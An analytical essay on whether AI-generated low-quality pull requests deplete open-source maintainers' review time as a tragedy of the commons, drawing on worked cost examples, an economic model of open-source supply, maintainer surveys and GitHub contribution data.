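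The supply of experts guarantees that there will be reviewers in ten years. That supply would be a shared resource in Hardin's sense if each company saved money by giving beginners' work to AI and counted on other companies to train the experts it will want to hire later. The Catch-22 post describes the resulting shortage but doesn't mention companies relying on one another to train experts. A developer who lets their skills decay mostly harms themselves and their employer.

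Trust erosion and skill atrophy are also the two least common labels, with 29 posts each, or 3 percent of the labelled posts. The evidence for two of the five resources therefore comes mainly from complaints that few people made. Five labels directly describe damage to one of the resources: reviewer burden, codebase degradation, knowledge-ecosystem degradation, trust erosion and skill atrophy. Even if the first three each appeared on 155 posts, the five would account for only 523 of the 1,603 labels, about a third. The four most common labels account for more than half and cover causes, defects in the tools, remedies and jokes.

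Baltes and colleagues treat the structural drivers as the reason people overuse the shared resources. That works for contribution graphs and bounties, which reward individuals for making more work for others. Mandates fit less well. A developer who has to use Cursor is following an order and may gain nothing from it. The executives who gave the order control the codebase and pay the reviewers, so the company bears much of the cost of their decision. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge this oddity, noting that the leaders who reward overuse will later complain about the degraded code.

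Lost enjoyment doesn't fit the tragedy of the commons. The developer who would rather write code than clean it up has lost something valuable, but it wasn't a shared resource. The developer who hopes to be paid for cleaning up doesn't fit either, because if companies pay well to repair their own slop, the people who caused the problem will bear part of its cost.

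## Whether review time fits the economic theory of a commons

Overuse of a shared resource is a tragedy of the commons in the economic sense only if five conditions hold. One person's use must leave less for others, and keeping people out must be difficult or expensive. Each user must gain from using more even when the group loses, and the users must have no effective way to agree on limits. The overuse must also damage the resource itself, so a pasture that is crowded every summer but recovers every winter doesn't qualify.

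Each use of review time clearly leaves less for others. Saffron (2025), a co-founder of the forum software Discourse, argues in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that AI tools have made code less work to write but not to review, so each incomplete pull request takes attention from requests that are ready.

The senders also have little chance to agree on limits. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her published 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. When they were allowed to talk, they took less and earned more in total, even though nobody could enforce an agreement. Strangers who send code to the date library are similarly isolated, since none of them knows how many others are doing the same. Colleagues in one office can talk at any time. On this evidence, overuse should be worse in open source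 than in companies, but the posts about reviewing came disproportionately from workplaces.

Lasting damage is the hardest condition to establish because reviewers who lose an hour to slop one week have new hours the next. But slop could destroy their willingness to review. Suppose five volunteers each give eight hours a week. If two quit in disgust, the weekly total falls from 40 hours to 24, and the remaining three face the same number of submissions, so another may quit. This lasting loss of reviewers would be a tragedy in Hardin's sense, but a temporary overload from which everyone recovered would not.

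### The arithmetic of one submission

A made-up example shows how the incentive works, with gains and losses in hours so that they can be added. An author spends 0.25 hours getting an agent to produce a submission, and values the credit from having it on a public profile at 0.5 hours, whether or not anyone merges it. A reviewer spends 1 hour on the submission, which has a 10 percent chance of being worth 5 hours to the project.

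The author gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 hours. On average, the project gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours of value for 1 hour of review, so it loses 0.5 hours. Together they lose 0.25 hours.

In general, a self-interested author submits whenever the credit *b* exceeds the effort *a*. The project loses whenever *pV* is less than *r*, where *p* is the chance that the submission is useful, *V* is the value of a useful submission, and *r* is the review time. The author's decision doesn't depend on *r*, so the author would still submit even if review took ten hours. The project would break even here if *p* were 20 percent.

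The total loss of 0.25 hours may be an underestimate, because it counts the author's credit as a gain for everyone. If a profile showing more contributions only moves a job interview from one applicant to another, there is no net gain, and the loss is 0.75 hours.

Now suppose the project requires evidence that takes 30 minutes to prepare, such as a test that reproduces the bug and an explanation of the fix. The author's effort rises to 0.75 hours, while the credit is still worth 0.5 hours. Submitting would mean a loss of 0.25 hours, so the author doesn't submit, and the project saves the half hour of review. The rule works in this example by deterring the submission, because if the author submitted anyway, and the evidence neither shortened the review nor improved the code, the total loss would grow to 0.75 hours.

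The evidence rule doesn't deter everyone. Another author uses the library, has a 40 percent chance of submitting something useful, and would save two hours if the fix went in. This author can expect to gain 0.8 hours from the fix and 0.5 from the credit, and still comes out 0.55 hours ahead after preparing the evidence. But the rule no longer separates this author from the careless one if an agent can do the half hour of work. If the careless author can generate the evidence in two minutes, the gain from submitting falls only from 15 minutes to 13.

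Better submissions change the result more. If each has a 40 percent chance of being useful, the project gains 2 − 1 = 1 hour from each review, and the total gain is 1.25 hours. There is no tragedy as long as somebody is free to review. But if the reviewers have only 40 hours a week, they can review only 40 submissions, and a forty-first helps the project only if it is better than one they would otherwise have read.

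The next table adds careless submissions, each with a 10 percent chance of being useful, to 40 careful ones, each with a 40 percent chance. The reviewers can't tell them apart before reading them, so they pick 40 at random.

| Submissions in a week | Careful ones reviewed | Careless ones reviewed | Expected value in hours | Net of 40 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 careful | 40 | 0 | 80 | +40 |
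| 40 careful, 40 careless | 20 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| 40 careful, 120 careless | 10 | 30 | 35 | −5 |

In the last row, the project would do better to review nothing. Thirty of the 40 careful contributors also get no answer that week. This harm occurs only when reviewers have limited hours and also receive bad code.

### Strangers with nothing to lose

Hardin's herdsmen need the pasture they are ruining, but a one-time contributor may never use the project again, so the harm is closer to pollution than to overgrazing. This difference hardly affects the decision to submit. In the worked example, a contributor who bore a tenth of the project's loss would lose 0.05 hours and still submit, and would decide against it only if they bore more than half of the loss.

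The difference matters more for the choice of remedy. Herdsmen have a reason to agree on limits because they will all go hungry if the pasture fails, while a stranger who submits slop to one project can move on to another. Pollution usually calls for a rule imposed on the polluter, such as a charge, a cap or a duty to treat the waste before releasing it. Requiring contributors to supply evidence before review is the equivalent of a duty to treat waste.

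The strangers do depend on one shared resource, the credit itself. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a 2026 press article, asks why maintainers and employers should value contributions made by pointing a tool at a project. If recruiters stop valuing such contributions and the credit falls below 0.25 hours, the author in the example has no reason to submit. The senders would then have depleted the resource they share, and the maintainers would welcome the result.

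AI vendors resemble herdsmen more than passing contributors do, because vendors depend on the shared resource. Baltes and colleagues point out that vendors train models on public code and documentation, so they risk their own tragedy of the commons if their tools' output degrades that material.

### Projects can refuse contributions

Review time isn't open to all in the way a common pasture is, because reviewers can refuse to review contributions. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports that a growing list of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests altogether, and that Cal.com closed its source in April 2026. One could even argue that each reviewer's hours are private property, which Hardin regarded as a cure for the tragedy of the commons.

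The best reply is that a project can easily refuse all submissions, but it takes work to refuse only the careless ones. Economists call something a common-pool resource if keeping people out is difficult, even when it is possible. Suppose a reviewer can tell in six minutes whether a submission is careful or careless. Sorting the 160 submissions in the table's last row takes 16 hours, which leaves 24 hours to review 24 careful ones. Those are worth 48 hours, so the project ends the week 8 hours ahead. That is better than losing 5 hours, but well short of the 40 it gained before the careless submissions arrived.

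Maintainers' ability to close a project to outside contributions weakens the claim that ruin is inevitable. Once they close it, strangers' submissions can't take more from the project than they add. But the project also gives up the 40 hours that careful contributors used to bring, and those contributors lose a way to join. Maintainers who keep a project open must think the good submissions are worth the trouble, or feel that closing it would be rude.

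### Bad management inside companies

In a company, the same owner pays both the author and the reviewer. The author gets credit for looking busy, which is worth nothing to the owner. If the submission in the example came from an employee, the owner would pay for 1.25 hours of work and get 0.5 hours of value. Unlike a herdsman, the owner bears all of the damage, so a sensible owner would stop such submissions. If they continue, management may be at fault.

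Baltes and colleagues partly explain how review time can be overused even when one company owns it. Companies that reward pull requests credit the people who write them but not the people who check them, and orders to use AI raise the number of requests without adding reviewers. Each employee then faces much the same choice as a herdsman on a common pasture, even though the company would prefer a different outcome. One department's use of AI can also take up another's time. In a Tildes forum discussion of the *Who cleans up* article, one developer wrote that AI is "very efficient at giving other people work". Non-developers at the company were quickly automating their own processes, and their questions, data requests and compliance meetings left the developer less time to program.

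Employees can overuse a colleague's time in the way the theory describes, but the overuse continues because someone who could stop it hasn't noticed or doesn't mind. Since so much of the evidence on reviewing comes from workplaces, management probably explains more of the posts than the commons argument does, though it explains little about the situation of the volunteer who runs the date library.

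### Effort as a sign of seriousness

Another explanation is that maintainers have lost information about contributors. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost any patch because the effort of writing one suggested that its author might stay with the project.

Suppose that writing a submission by hand took 4 hours and the credit for it was worth 0.5 hours of effort. Only people who got at least 3.5 hours' worth of other benefit, from using the fix or learning the code, would submit. Once an agent cuts the effort to 0.25 hours, the credit alone justifies submitting, so everyone else can submit too, and the reviewer can't tell the two groups apart from the code. Economists would call this the loss of a costly signal.

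AI also lowers the value of reviewing imperfect work. According to the *Who cleans up* article, newcomers used to build knowledge of a project gradually and might one day become trusted maintainers. If a review had a 2 percent chance of producing a maintainer worth 50 hours to the project, that added 1 hour to its expected value, enough to turn the example's loss of 0.5 hours into a gain of 0.5. A contributor who only forwards comments to an agent learns little, so the same flawed code is no longer worth the reviewer's time.

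This explanation is compatible with a commons, since the effort of writing code used to limit submissions and agents removed that limit. The two diagnoses still lead to different expectations about trusted contributors. If the lost signal were the whole problem, a project could solve it with another signal, such as a contributor's record of past work. But known, careful people with agents can also send more than anyone has time to read, and curl has received accurate AI-assisted reports faster than its maintainers can comfortably handle. A new signal would help reviewers choose what to read, but it wouldn't give them more time.

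### Cheaper review

Agents can also save maintainers time. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes using them to revive a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing system WordPress. Balter had made only seven commits (recorded changes) to the plugin in 2023. The agents did the tedious work and Balter read every diff, which took minutes rather than evenings. If review in the worked example took 15 minutes instead of an hour, the project would gain 0.25 hours from a submission with only a 10 percent chance of being useful.

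However, Balter chose the tasks and knew the plugin well, and a reviewer has neither advantage with a stranger's submission. There may also be more to review. In *You will be busier by a lot*, an interview by Biberovic (2026), Jorge Castro of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, who runs the Bluefin project with agents, argues that shipping faster means more work for maintainers. If each review takes a quarter of the time but submissions increase fivefold, reviewers spend 25 percent more time in total. Faster review can prevent a tragedy only if review speeds up more than submissions grow, and the theory doesn't predict whether it will.

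### AI use and maintainers' income

AI could also harm open source without anyone overusing a shared resource. The original study mentions Prause, who applied the commons idea to software documentation in 2011. Writing documentation does little for the individual developer, but everyone suffers when it is missing. Economists would usually call documentation an undersupplied public good, because reading a manual doesn't use it up.

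In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the economists Koren, Békés and colleagues argue that AI could make open-source software itself undersupplied. They released the paper in January 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued it as a discussion paper in February. They use "vibe coding" to mean building software through an AI agent that picks and assembles open-source packages, often without the user reading the documentation or dealing with the maintainers.

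A programmer who needed to convert dates used to search for a library, read its documentation and perhaps notice that the maintainer sold support. Now an agent installs the library, and the programmer may never learn its name. The library works as well as before and another copy costs nothing, but the maintainer has lost a possible customer, donor or employer. The same maintainer may also complain of too many pull requests from strangers. The two problems need different remedies, because limiting pull requests wouldn't restore the lost income and a grant wouldn't shorten the review queue.

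In the model, a developer pays to build a project, finds out how good it is, and shares it if the expected reward covers a fixed cost of sharing. Users choose among the shared packages and favour the better ones. Developers keep entering until the expected profit just covers the cost of development. They build new software partly from existing software, so a richer supply of packages makes the next one cheaper to develop. Even without AI there are too few packages, because developers receive only part of the value users get from their work.

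| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Share of use that goes through AI | 0.7 in the main case |
| *π* | Developer's reward per user | Unchanged in the short run, falls in the long run |
| *β* | Weight of existing software, as opposed to labour, in making new software | 1/3 |
| *θ* | How readily users switch between direct and AI use of a package | 3 or 4 |
| *σ* | How readily users switch between packages | About 1.5 |
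| *γ* | How similar projects are in quality (a low value means a few are far better than the rest) | 3 |
| *u* | Productivity gain from AI, equal to (1 − *v*)^(−1/*θ*) | 1.49 when *θ* is 3 |
| *m* | Number of projects that developers build | Starts at *m*₀ |

In the short run, developers use AI to build software but users still visit projects themselves, so the reward per user doesn't change. Writing *η* for 1 − *β*/*γ*, the number of projects becomes

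*m*/*m*₀ = (1 − *v*)^(−*β*/(*θη*))

With *v* at 0.7 and *θ* at 3, developers build about 16 percent more projects, and the average quality of the shared ones rises by about 5 percent. The number of shared projects stays the same, because more projects compete for the same users and the weaker ones aren't worth sharing. Koren and colleagues connect the unshared projects with complaints about AI slop. This kind of slop is less troublesome than unwanted pull requests, because a project that nobody uses takes up no reviewer's time.

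In the long run, users switch to AI as well. If only direct users bring in any reward, *π* falls to 1 − *v* of its old level, and

*m*/*m*₀ = (1 − *v*)^(1 + *β*(1/*σ* − 1/*θ*)/*η*)

With the same values, 74 percent fewer projects are now built and 70 percent fewer are shared. Average quality falls by about 5 percent and the total benefit to users by about 36 percent, even after counting the convenience of AI.

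The reason is a mismatch between costs and rewards. With 70 percent of use going through AI, packages become 49 percent more productive to work with. Existing software accounts for only a third of the input to new software, so development costs fall by only about 12 percent. To keep as many developers as before, the reward per user must satisfy

*π*/*π*₀ ≥ (1 − *v*)^*ω*, where *ω* = (1/*θ*)/(1/*β* + 1/*σ* − 1/*γ*)

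Here *π*₀ is the reward before AI and *ω* is 0.1, so the reward can fall by only about 11 percent before a maintainer stops, but it falls by 70 percent. A maintainer who earned 100,000 euros a year from customers who arrived through the documentation would need about 89,000 to continue but would get 30,000.

### Tailwind, Stack Overflow and the assumptions

Koren and colleagues point to Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, although more people than ever were using Tailwind. Customers discovered the company's paid products through the documentation. This is close to the situation in the model, but revenue would have fallen by only about 40 percent if it had simply followed visits. Tailwind sells ready-made page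 components, which agents can also write, so some customers may have known about the products but no longer needed them.

They also cite a decline in activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less accessible or less useful. This is good evidence that programmers asked one another fewer questions in public, but it doesn't show that package authors lost money.

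The most important assumption, which the paper's title doesn't mention, is that all reward comes from direct users. Koren and colleagues drop it later in the paper and calculate what would keep the number of developers steady at 70 percent AI use. Either AI users would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much as direct users, or at least 84 percent of income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company licences. They doubt that many projects are near that level. But they also cite a survey estimate that organisations put 7.7 billion dollars a year into open source, mainly as employees' working time, and an employer who pays for maintenance may not care who reads the documentation. Bleasel adds that some developers publish useful code and expect nothing back.

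The model also keeps the number of users fixed. If AI increased total use, direct use could stay steady, but with 70 percent of use going through AI, the total would have to grow to 3.3 times its former level. Probabl's *Data deep dive #1* counts over 2 billion downloads of the machine-learning library scikit-learn in a year, 93 percent more than the year before, but doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. Downloads also exaggerate use, since automated tests may download a package again each time they run. Even if use had really doubled, direct use would be 40 percent lower with the same share going through AI.

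Another weakness of the model is that AI makes existing packages easier to use but doesn't change the cost of a developer's own labour. If agents also cut that cost by about 84 percent, developers would build as many projects as before despite the loss of reward. A cut that large seems plausible for a small package in late 2026. The number of shared projects would still fall by 70 percent, because in the model it depends only on the reward per user and the cost of sharing. But an agent can also write the instructions and prepare the release, which lowers the cost of sharing.

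Counts of new packages suggest that this may be happening. According to Socket's *AI has taken over open source*, by May 2026 AI was more than doubling the monthly number of new packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. In the model's short run, the number of shared packages shouldn't rise. Socket identified AI's influence by counting em dashes in the packages' introductory files, a crude method, and a new package may have no users. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found a smaller change in Python. Packages created after ChatGPT launched had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those from 2014, but the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools.

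The researchers have since looked for the missing contact directly. According to the *Who cleans up* article, they tested six coding models and found that packages the models often recommended had large increases in downloads without a matching increase in the engagement that sustains maintainers. They expected this pattern, although the models may recommend packages that were already growing for other reasons.

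Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, found a somewhat different pattern. He compared 1,351 packages available in both Python and R before and after access to GitHub's coding assistant Copilot widened in October 2021. Copilot fully supported Python but not R. Its arrival raised downloads of the Python versions by 10.3 percent and forks by 2.6 percent. Forking a package takes more interest than downloading it, so engagement rose a little where Koren and colleagues would eventually expect it to fall. Projects also came to rely more heavily on packages that were already popular, which suggests that maintainers of little-known packages face more risk than the averages imply. But Copilot mostly completed lines of code for people who still chose their own packages, so the experiment resembles the short run in Koren and colleagues' model. An agent that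 chooses the packages itself could have a different effect.

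## Surveys of maintainers and developers

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, who could take part whether or not they had complained about AI slop. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop. They also reported large time savings, which hardly anyone mentioned in the Reddit and Hacker News posts. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, sponsored the work, with additional support from Futurewei and two of the foundation's own projects.

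### Who answered

The welcome page of the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* addressed contributors and maintainers "who may or may not use generative AI". According to Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, the foundation recruited people through its newsletters, its social media accounts, and partners that included Red Hat. The survey took 15 to 20 minutes and was available in English, Chinese and Japanese. Respondents received a discount on the foundation's training courses.

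A survey is a better way to find out how common a complaint is than searching for an insult such as "slop". The Linux Foundation's invitation asked about both challenges and opportunities, which gave satisfied users a reason to reply. But people who read a foundation's newsletter are probably more involved in open source than the average contributor, and someone who sends generated pull requests to dozens of projects is unlikely to subscribe. The respondents therefore probably included more people who receive slop than people who send it.

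The sample is also small, and many respondents skipped questions. Only 119 answered the one about AI policies, and 35 percent of them said that their project had a formal policy permitting AI use. If those 119 were a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/119) ≈ 0.086

If the respondents were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 26 and 44 percent. They chose whether to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 35 percent is also a share of respondents rather than projects, so if three maintainers of one project replied, their project's policy counted three times.

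Another 10 percent said their project banned AI contributions, so 45 percent in total had a formal rule of some kind. A further 23 percent planned to write a policy, and 32 percent had no such plans.

### An estimate of a quarter

The figure of 25 percent comes from 111 respondents, who estimated the share of slop among the pull requests their projects received. Nobody checked the estimates against the actual requests. A maintainer who spent an evening on one slop request will remember it better than ten routine ones, which could make the estimate too high. Estimates would also leave out any slop that maintainers merged without noticing, which would make them too low.

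News coverage has stated the estimate more firmly than the Linux Foundation did. The headline of the foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, refers to pull requests that "are Considered AI Slop". The French news site Goodtech left out "Considered" in its headline, *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »* ("A quarter of open-source pull requests are AI slop").

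Accounts of the survey also differ on what the quarter includes. Hilary Carter, who leads the foundation's research, describes the requests as low-quality and AI-generated in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post with the same main title as the report. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, says the large-project figure covers changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include a good change written by an agent and a bad one written by hand. Carter's description is closer to the usual meaning of slop.

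Averaging maintainers' estimates may not give the share of all pull requests that are slop, even if every estimate is accurate. Suppose one project receives 1,000 requests, 31 percent of them slop, and another receives 20, 5 percent of them slop. The average of the two maintainers' answers is 18 percent, but slop makes up about 30 percent of the requests. Since respondents from large projects gave higher estimates, a simple average could understate the overall share.

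If a quarter of the queue is slop, the burden is serious but not ruinous, at least with the invented values used earlier, where a careful submission was worth 2 hours on average, a careless one was worth half an hour, and each took an hour to review. Reviewers who pick 40 requests at random from such a queue would read 30 careful ones and 10 careless ones. The project would gain a net 25 hours from that week's reviewing, compared with 40 if every request were careful. Reviewing at random would stop being worthwhile only if careless requests made up more than two-thirds of the queue. Real projects will have other values, but a quarter of the queue being slop doesn't by itself show that review wastes time.

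### Large projects and burnout

Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors reported the heaviest load. They put the share of slop at 31 percent, and 69 percent of them said that contributions had increased since the rise of generative AI, compared with 59 percent of all maintainers. The 69 and 59 percent figures show how many maintainers reported an increase, not how large it was.

Large projects don't necessarily spread the work over more reviewers, although Zorz remarks that one might expect them to. A project can have 50 contributors but fewer people who can approve changes, as in Eghbal's stadium projects. Well-known projects may also attract more slop because a contribution to one looks better on a CV. The survey's results are consistent with both explanations.

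Among maintainers of large projects, 64 percent reported longer reviews. Carter describes this as longer "review cycles", which could mean that each request takes longer to read or waits longer for an answer. The second meaning matters more to the commons argument, because the forum posts hardly mentioned delays to other people's contributions. If the maintainers meant waiting time, their answers provide some of the missing evidence, although they don't distinguish delays caused by slop from those caused by a larger number of good requests.

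Burnout was the top concern on large projects, at 63 percent, just ahead of the quality of contributions at 60 percent. Among 100 maintainers, that difference would be three people, too few to establish which concern is more common. On smaller projects, quality ranked first. The survey compared large and small projects at one time, so it doesn't show that concerns have changed, though Carter writes that burnout "has displaced code quality as the primary concern" on large projects.

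Being concerned about burnout is also different from being burned out, and older surveys asked about burnout in other ways. In an Intel survey cited by LeadDev, 26 percent of respondents named burnout as a challenge, fewer than the 36 percent who named documentation and onboarding. Stormy's Corner's *Is AI Killing Open Source Software* gives a burnout figure of 44 percent for maintainers, and adds that 60 percent are unpaid and 60 percent have considered quitting. The figures of 26, 44 and 63 percent should not be read as a rising trend, because the surveys asked different questions of different people. The older figures show that many maintainers were already struggling for reasons unrelated to slop.

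The concern about burnout makes a lasting loss of reviewers more plausible, but showing that it is happening would require data on how many maintainers have left and why.

### Time saved

Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 52 percent on average. Those who used AI also said it cut their review time by more than 40 percent. Goodtech reports that discussion of proposed changes, one of six activities the foundation asked about, took 19 percent less time. Twenty-one percent said AI made the most complex tasks take longer.

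These are firsthand accounts of the gain from using AI, which the forum posts mostly lacked. Some come from maintainers, so the herdsmen and their victims are sometimes the same people. A maintainer who loses three hours a week to strangers' slop but saves five on their own code is better off overall, though the slop may still irritate them just as much.

AI can save time on review even if reviews on large projects have become longer. It might save a reviewer time on a familiar colleague's work and much less on a stranger's. Growth in the number of requests could also have offset the time saved, and a rise of two-thirds would be enough. Three in four maintainers already used AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic, so refusal to use the tools doesn't fully explain the longer reviews.

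Goodtech also reports that 66 percent of developers used the time they saved to reduce technical debt, 63 percent to build features and 58 percent to learn. The first figure is some evidence against the posters who expected AI to make debt accumulate faster, although the same developers could be adding debt in some changes and removing it in others.

Seventy-one percent of maintainers said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But more maintainers said that new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less, so some of the benefit to newcomers comes out of the maintainers' time. Fifty-three percent said that AI had not improved trust within their community, and 13 percent said that it had. The 53 percent may include many maintainers who saw no change, so the figure is weak evidence for the erosion of trust that Baltes and colleagues describe.

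### Careful contributors and careless requests

About 61 percent of contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Maintainers thought a quarter of what they received was slop. Some contributors may have exaggerated their care, as people do when a survey asks about good habits. But both results could be accurate. If 90 of 100 contributors each send one careful pull request, and the other ten each send three careless ones, a quarter of the pull requests are slop.

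A remedy aimed at every contributor would then mostly inconvenience people who cause no trouble. It might still be worthwhile if maintainers couldn't otherwise identify the ten who do. About a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions. Others relied on reading the code or on knowing the contributor, but the second method does little to help careful contributors whom the maintainers don't know.

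### Surveys of other developers

More than 49,000 people answered Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which asked about AI in programming generally. Forty-six percent of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 33 percent trusted it. The most common frustration, reported by 66 percent, was answers that were almost right, and 45 percent complained that debugging generated code took more time.

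These complaints came from people using the tools themselves. When a developer spends an hour correcting an almost-right answer before submitting it, the burden of the mistake falls on the developer, and the reviewer may never learn of it. Reviewers receive slop when developers skip that work. Distrust of AI output may therefore partly be a sign that developers are checking their work, even though it sounds like support for the commons argument.

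DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, lists improved individual productivity and well-being among the main findings of a report on generative AI. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, more than 80 percent said AI had made them more productive, while 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it generated. Many people evidently find AI useful without trusting it. Both 2025 surveys predate the agents of late 2026, so their figures on accuracy may be out of date.

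A smaller survey of IT workers had similarly mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski, 2025) gives preliminary results in which 97 percent of respondents used generative AI and respondents reported significant gains in personal productivity, but 64.2 percent named inaccurate output as a challenge. Workers whose organisations had adopted more AI also tended to think their organisations were more efficient, with a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because the same people reported both adoption and efficiency, enthusiasm for AI could have raised both answers.

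Companies that sell open-source products seem content with AI so far. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to another Linux Foundation survey, in which 72 percent of commercial open-source companies said AI's effect on them was positive on balance. This seems to conflict with the prediction by Koren and colleagues that AI will cut maintainers off from their income. However, their prediction concerned the long run, and the survey leaves out companies that had already failed.

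### Workslop

People in offices where nobody writes software make similar complaints. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. It defines workslop as AI-generated work that looks good but does too little to advance the task, such as a polished report that leaves out what the reader needed. About 40 percent of the employees said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

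The article turns those estimates into a cost of 186 dollars a month for each affected employee. With 41 percent of staff affected, an organisation of 10,000 people would lose about 9 million dollars a year. This total multiplies several guesses, including the recipients' guesses that AI had produced the work. The survey also did not compare this work with bad reports that people wrote by themselves, which already wasted plenty of office time before 2022. BetterUp, the company that ran the survey with researchers at Stanford, sells coaching to employers and so has an interest in problems that training might solve. The survey suggests that people in many occupations recognise the experience the forum posters described, but the cost estimate deserves little weight.

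### Hours and authorship

Surveys like these can show that a perception is widespread among respondents. The Linux Foundation's results are good evidence that the feeling of being overloaded extends well beyond people who insult AI online, and that many who feel overloaded also like the tools.

Lost hours are harder to establish. To say that AI cut coding time by 52 percent, a developer has to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. A maintainer who says that reviews have become longer can compare them with earlier reviews they remember, but probably didn't time them.

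Respondents also can't reliably say which changes AI wrote. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes generated code as "virtually impossible to distinguish" from code written by hand, so it studies cases in which developers mentioned using AI. This method avoids guessing but misses developers who don't disclose their use, and about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation's survey said they never did. Nondisclosure seems to be far more common in the pull requests that maintainers complain about. Vanderose found that authors had disclosed AI use in only 14 percent of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, including 1 percent in which they did so after a maintainer asked.

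## What project records show

GitHub records when each pull request arrives, who opens it, the comments on it and whether anyone merges it. Counting from these records avoids the guesswork in surveys, but they don't show how many hours reviewers spend or reliably identify slop, so researchers have to look for slop indirectly. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in 2025 that they would not have expected from the previous two years' data. The title compares slop to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones.

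### A forecast for 2025

Afroz and colleagues started from a public directory of projects that offer tasks to beginners and kept those with at least 5,000 GitHub stars (which work like bookmarks), steady activity and a history going back to 2023. The remaining 294 projects received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues between January 2023 and December 2025. The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, but the data still include any agent that worked through a developer's own account.

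A statistical model then learned the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and forecast those for 2025. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the forecast. The model belongs to a family called Bayesian structural time series, and the simplest member of that family has two equations:

*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

*μ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ*ₜ + *η*ₜ

*y*ₜ is the number of pull requests in week *t*, *μ*ₜ is the underlying level, *ε*ₜ is the noise of a single week, and *η*ₜ is a small random drift in the level. The model estimates the usual size of the noise and the drift from the 2023 and 2024 data, then forecasts that 2025 will stay near the level at the end of 2024, within a margin that widens with time. If the actual average for 2025 falls well outside that margin, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

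| Difference from the forecast | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.8%) | +497 (+6.9%) | +25 (+5.8%) |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues per week | −431 (−8.1%) | −453 (−12.4%) | +58 (+4.0%, uncertain) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

A one-time contributor is someone who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a given project. The percentages are relative to the forecast, so the 18.18 percent drop means that projects merged about 41 of every 100 pull requests from one-time contributors, instead of the 50 that earlier years suggested.

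Issue volume fell, although Afroz and colleagues had predicted a rise. It recovered sharply late in the year, and they suggest that AI affected pull requests first and issues later, once agents could search a project for bugs and write reports.

### Strangers and regulars

About 497 of the extra pull requests each week came from people who had contributed to the same project at least twice, and only about 25 came from one-time contributors. Spread over 294 projects, those 25 amount to about one extra request per project every twelve weeks.

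Some of those people may still be effectively strangers to a maintainer. Someone who sends three careless requests in an afternoon and never comes back counts as recurring, as does an employee who has worked on the project for ten years. The records can't show how many of the 497 belong to each group.

One example suggests that insiders supplied a good part of the increase. Kibana, Elastic's program for charting data, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. If its forecast was close to its 2024 average, Kibana alone supplied about 180 of the 520 extra requests. Elastic's own staff work on Kibana, so much of that growth could have come from the company's developers producing more than before.

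Recurring contributors also account for most of the additional unmerged requests. Their merge rate fell by about three percentage points on roughly 7,700 requests a week, leaving about 230 more unmerged each week. The rate for one-time contributors fell by nine points, but they submitted only about 450 requests a week, so about 40 more went unmerged. If the growth in requests did deplete reviewers' time, most of the people responsible were closer to Hardin's herdsmen than to passing polluters, since they had at least some continuing interest in the project. Many of them could also talk to one another, which led people to take less in Ostrom's experiments.

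The fall in one-time contributors' merge rate is the largest change in the pull-request data, and it has at least three possible causes. The contributors' code may have got worse. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of unfamiliar names and closed good requests along with bad ones. Or reviewers may have run out of time, since a request that nobody reads also counts as unmerged. In the last two cases, other people's slop makes it harder for careful newcomers to get their code merged.

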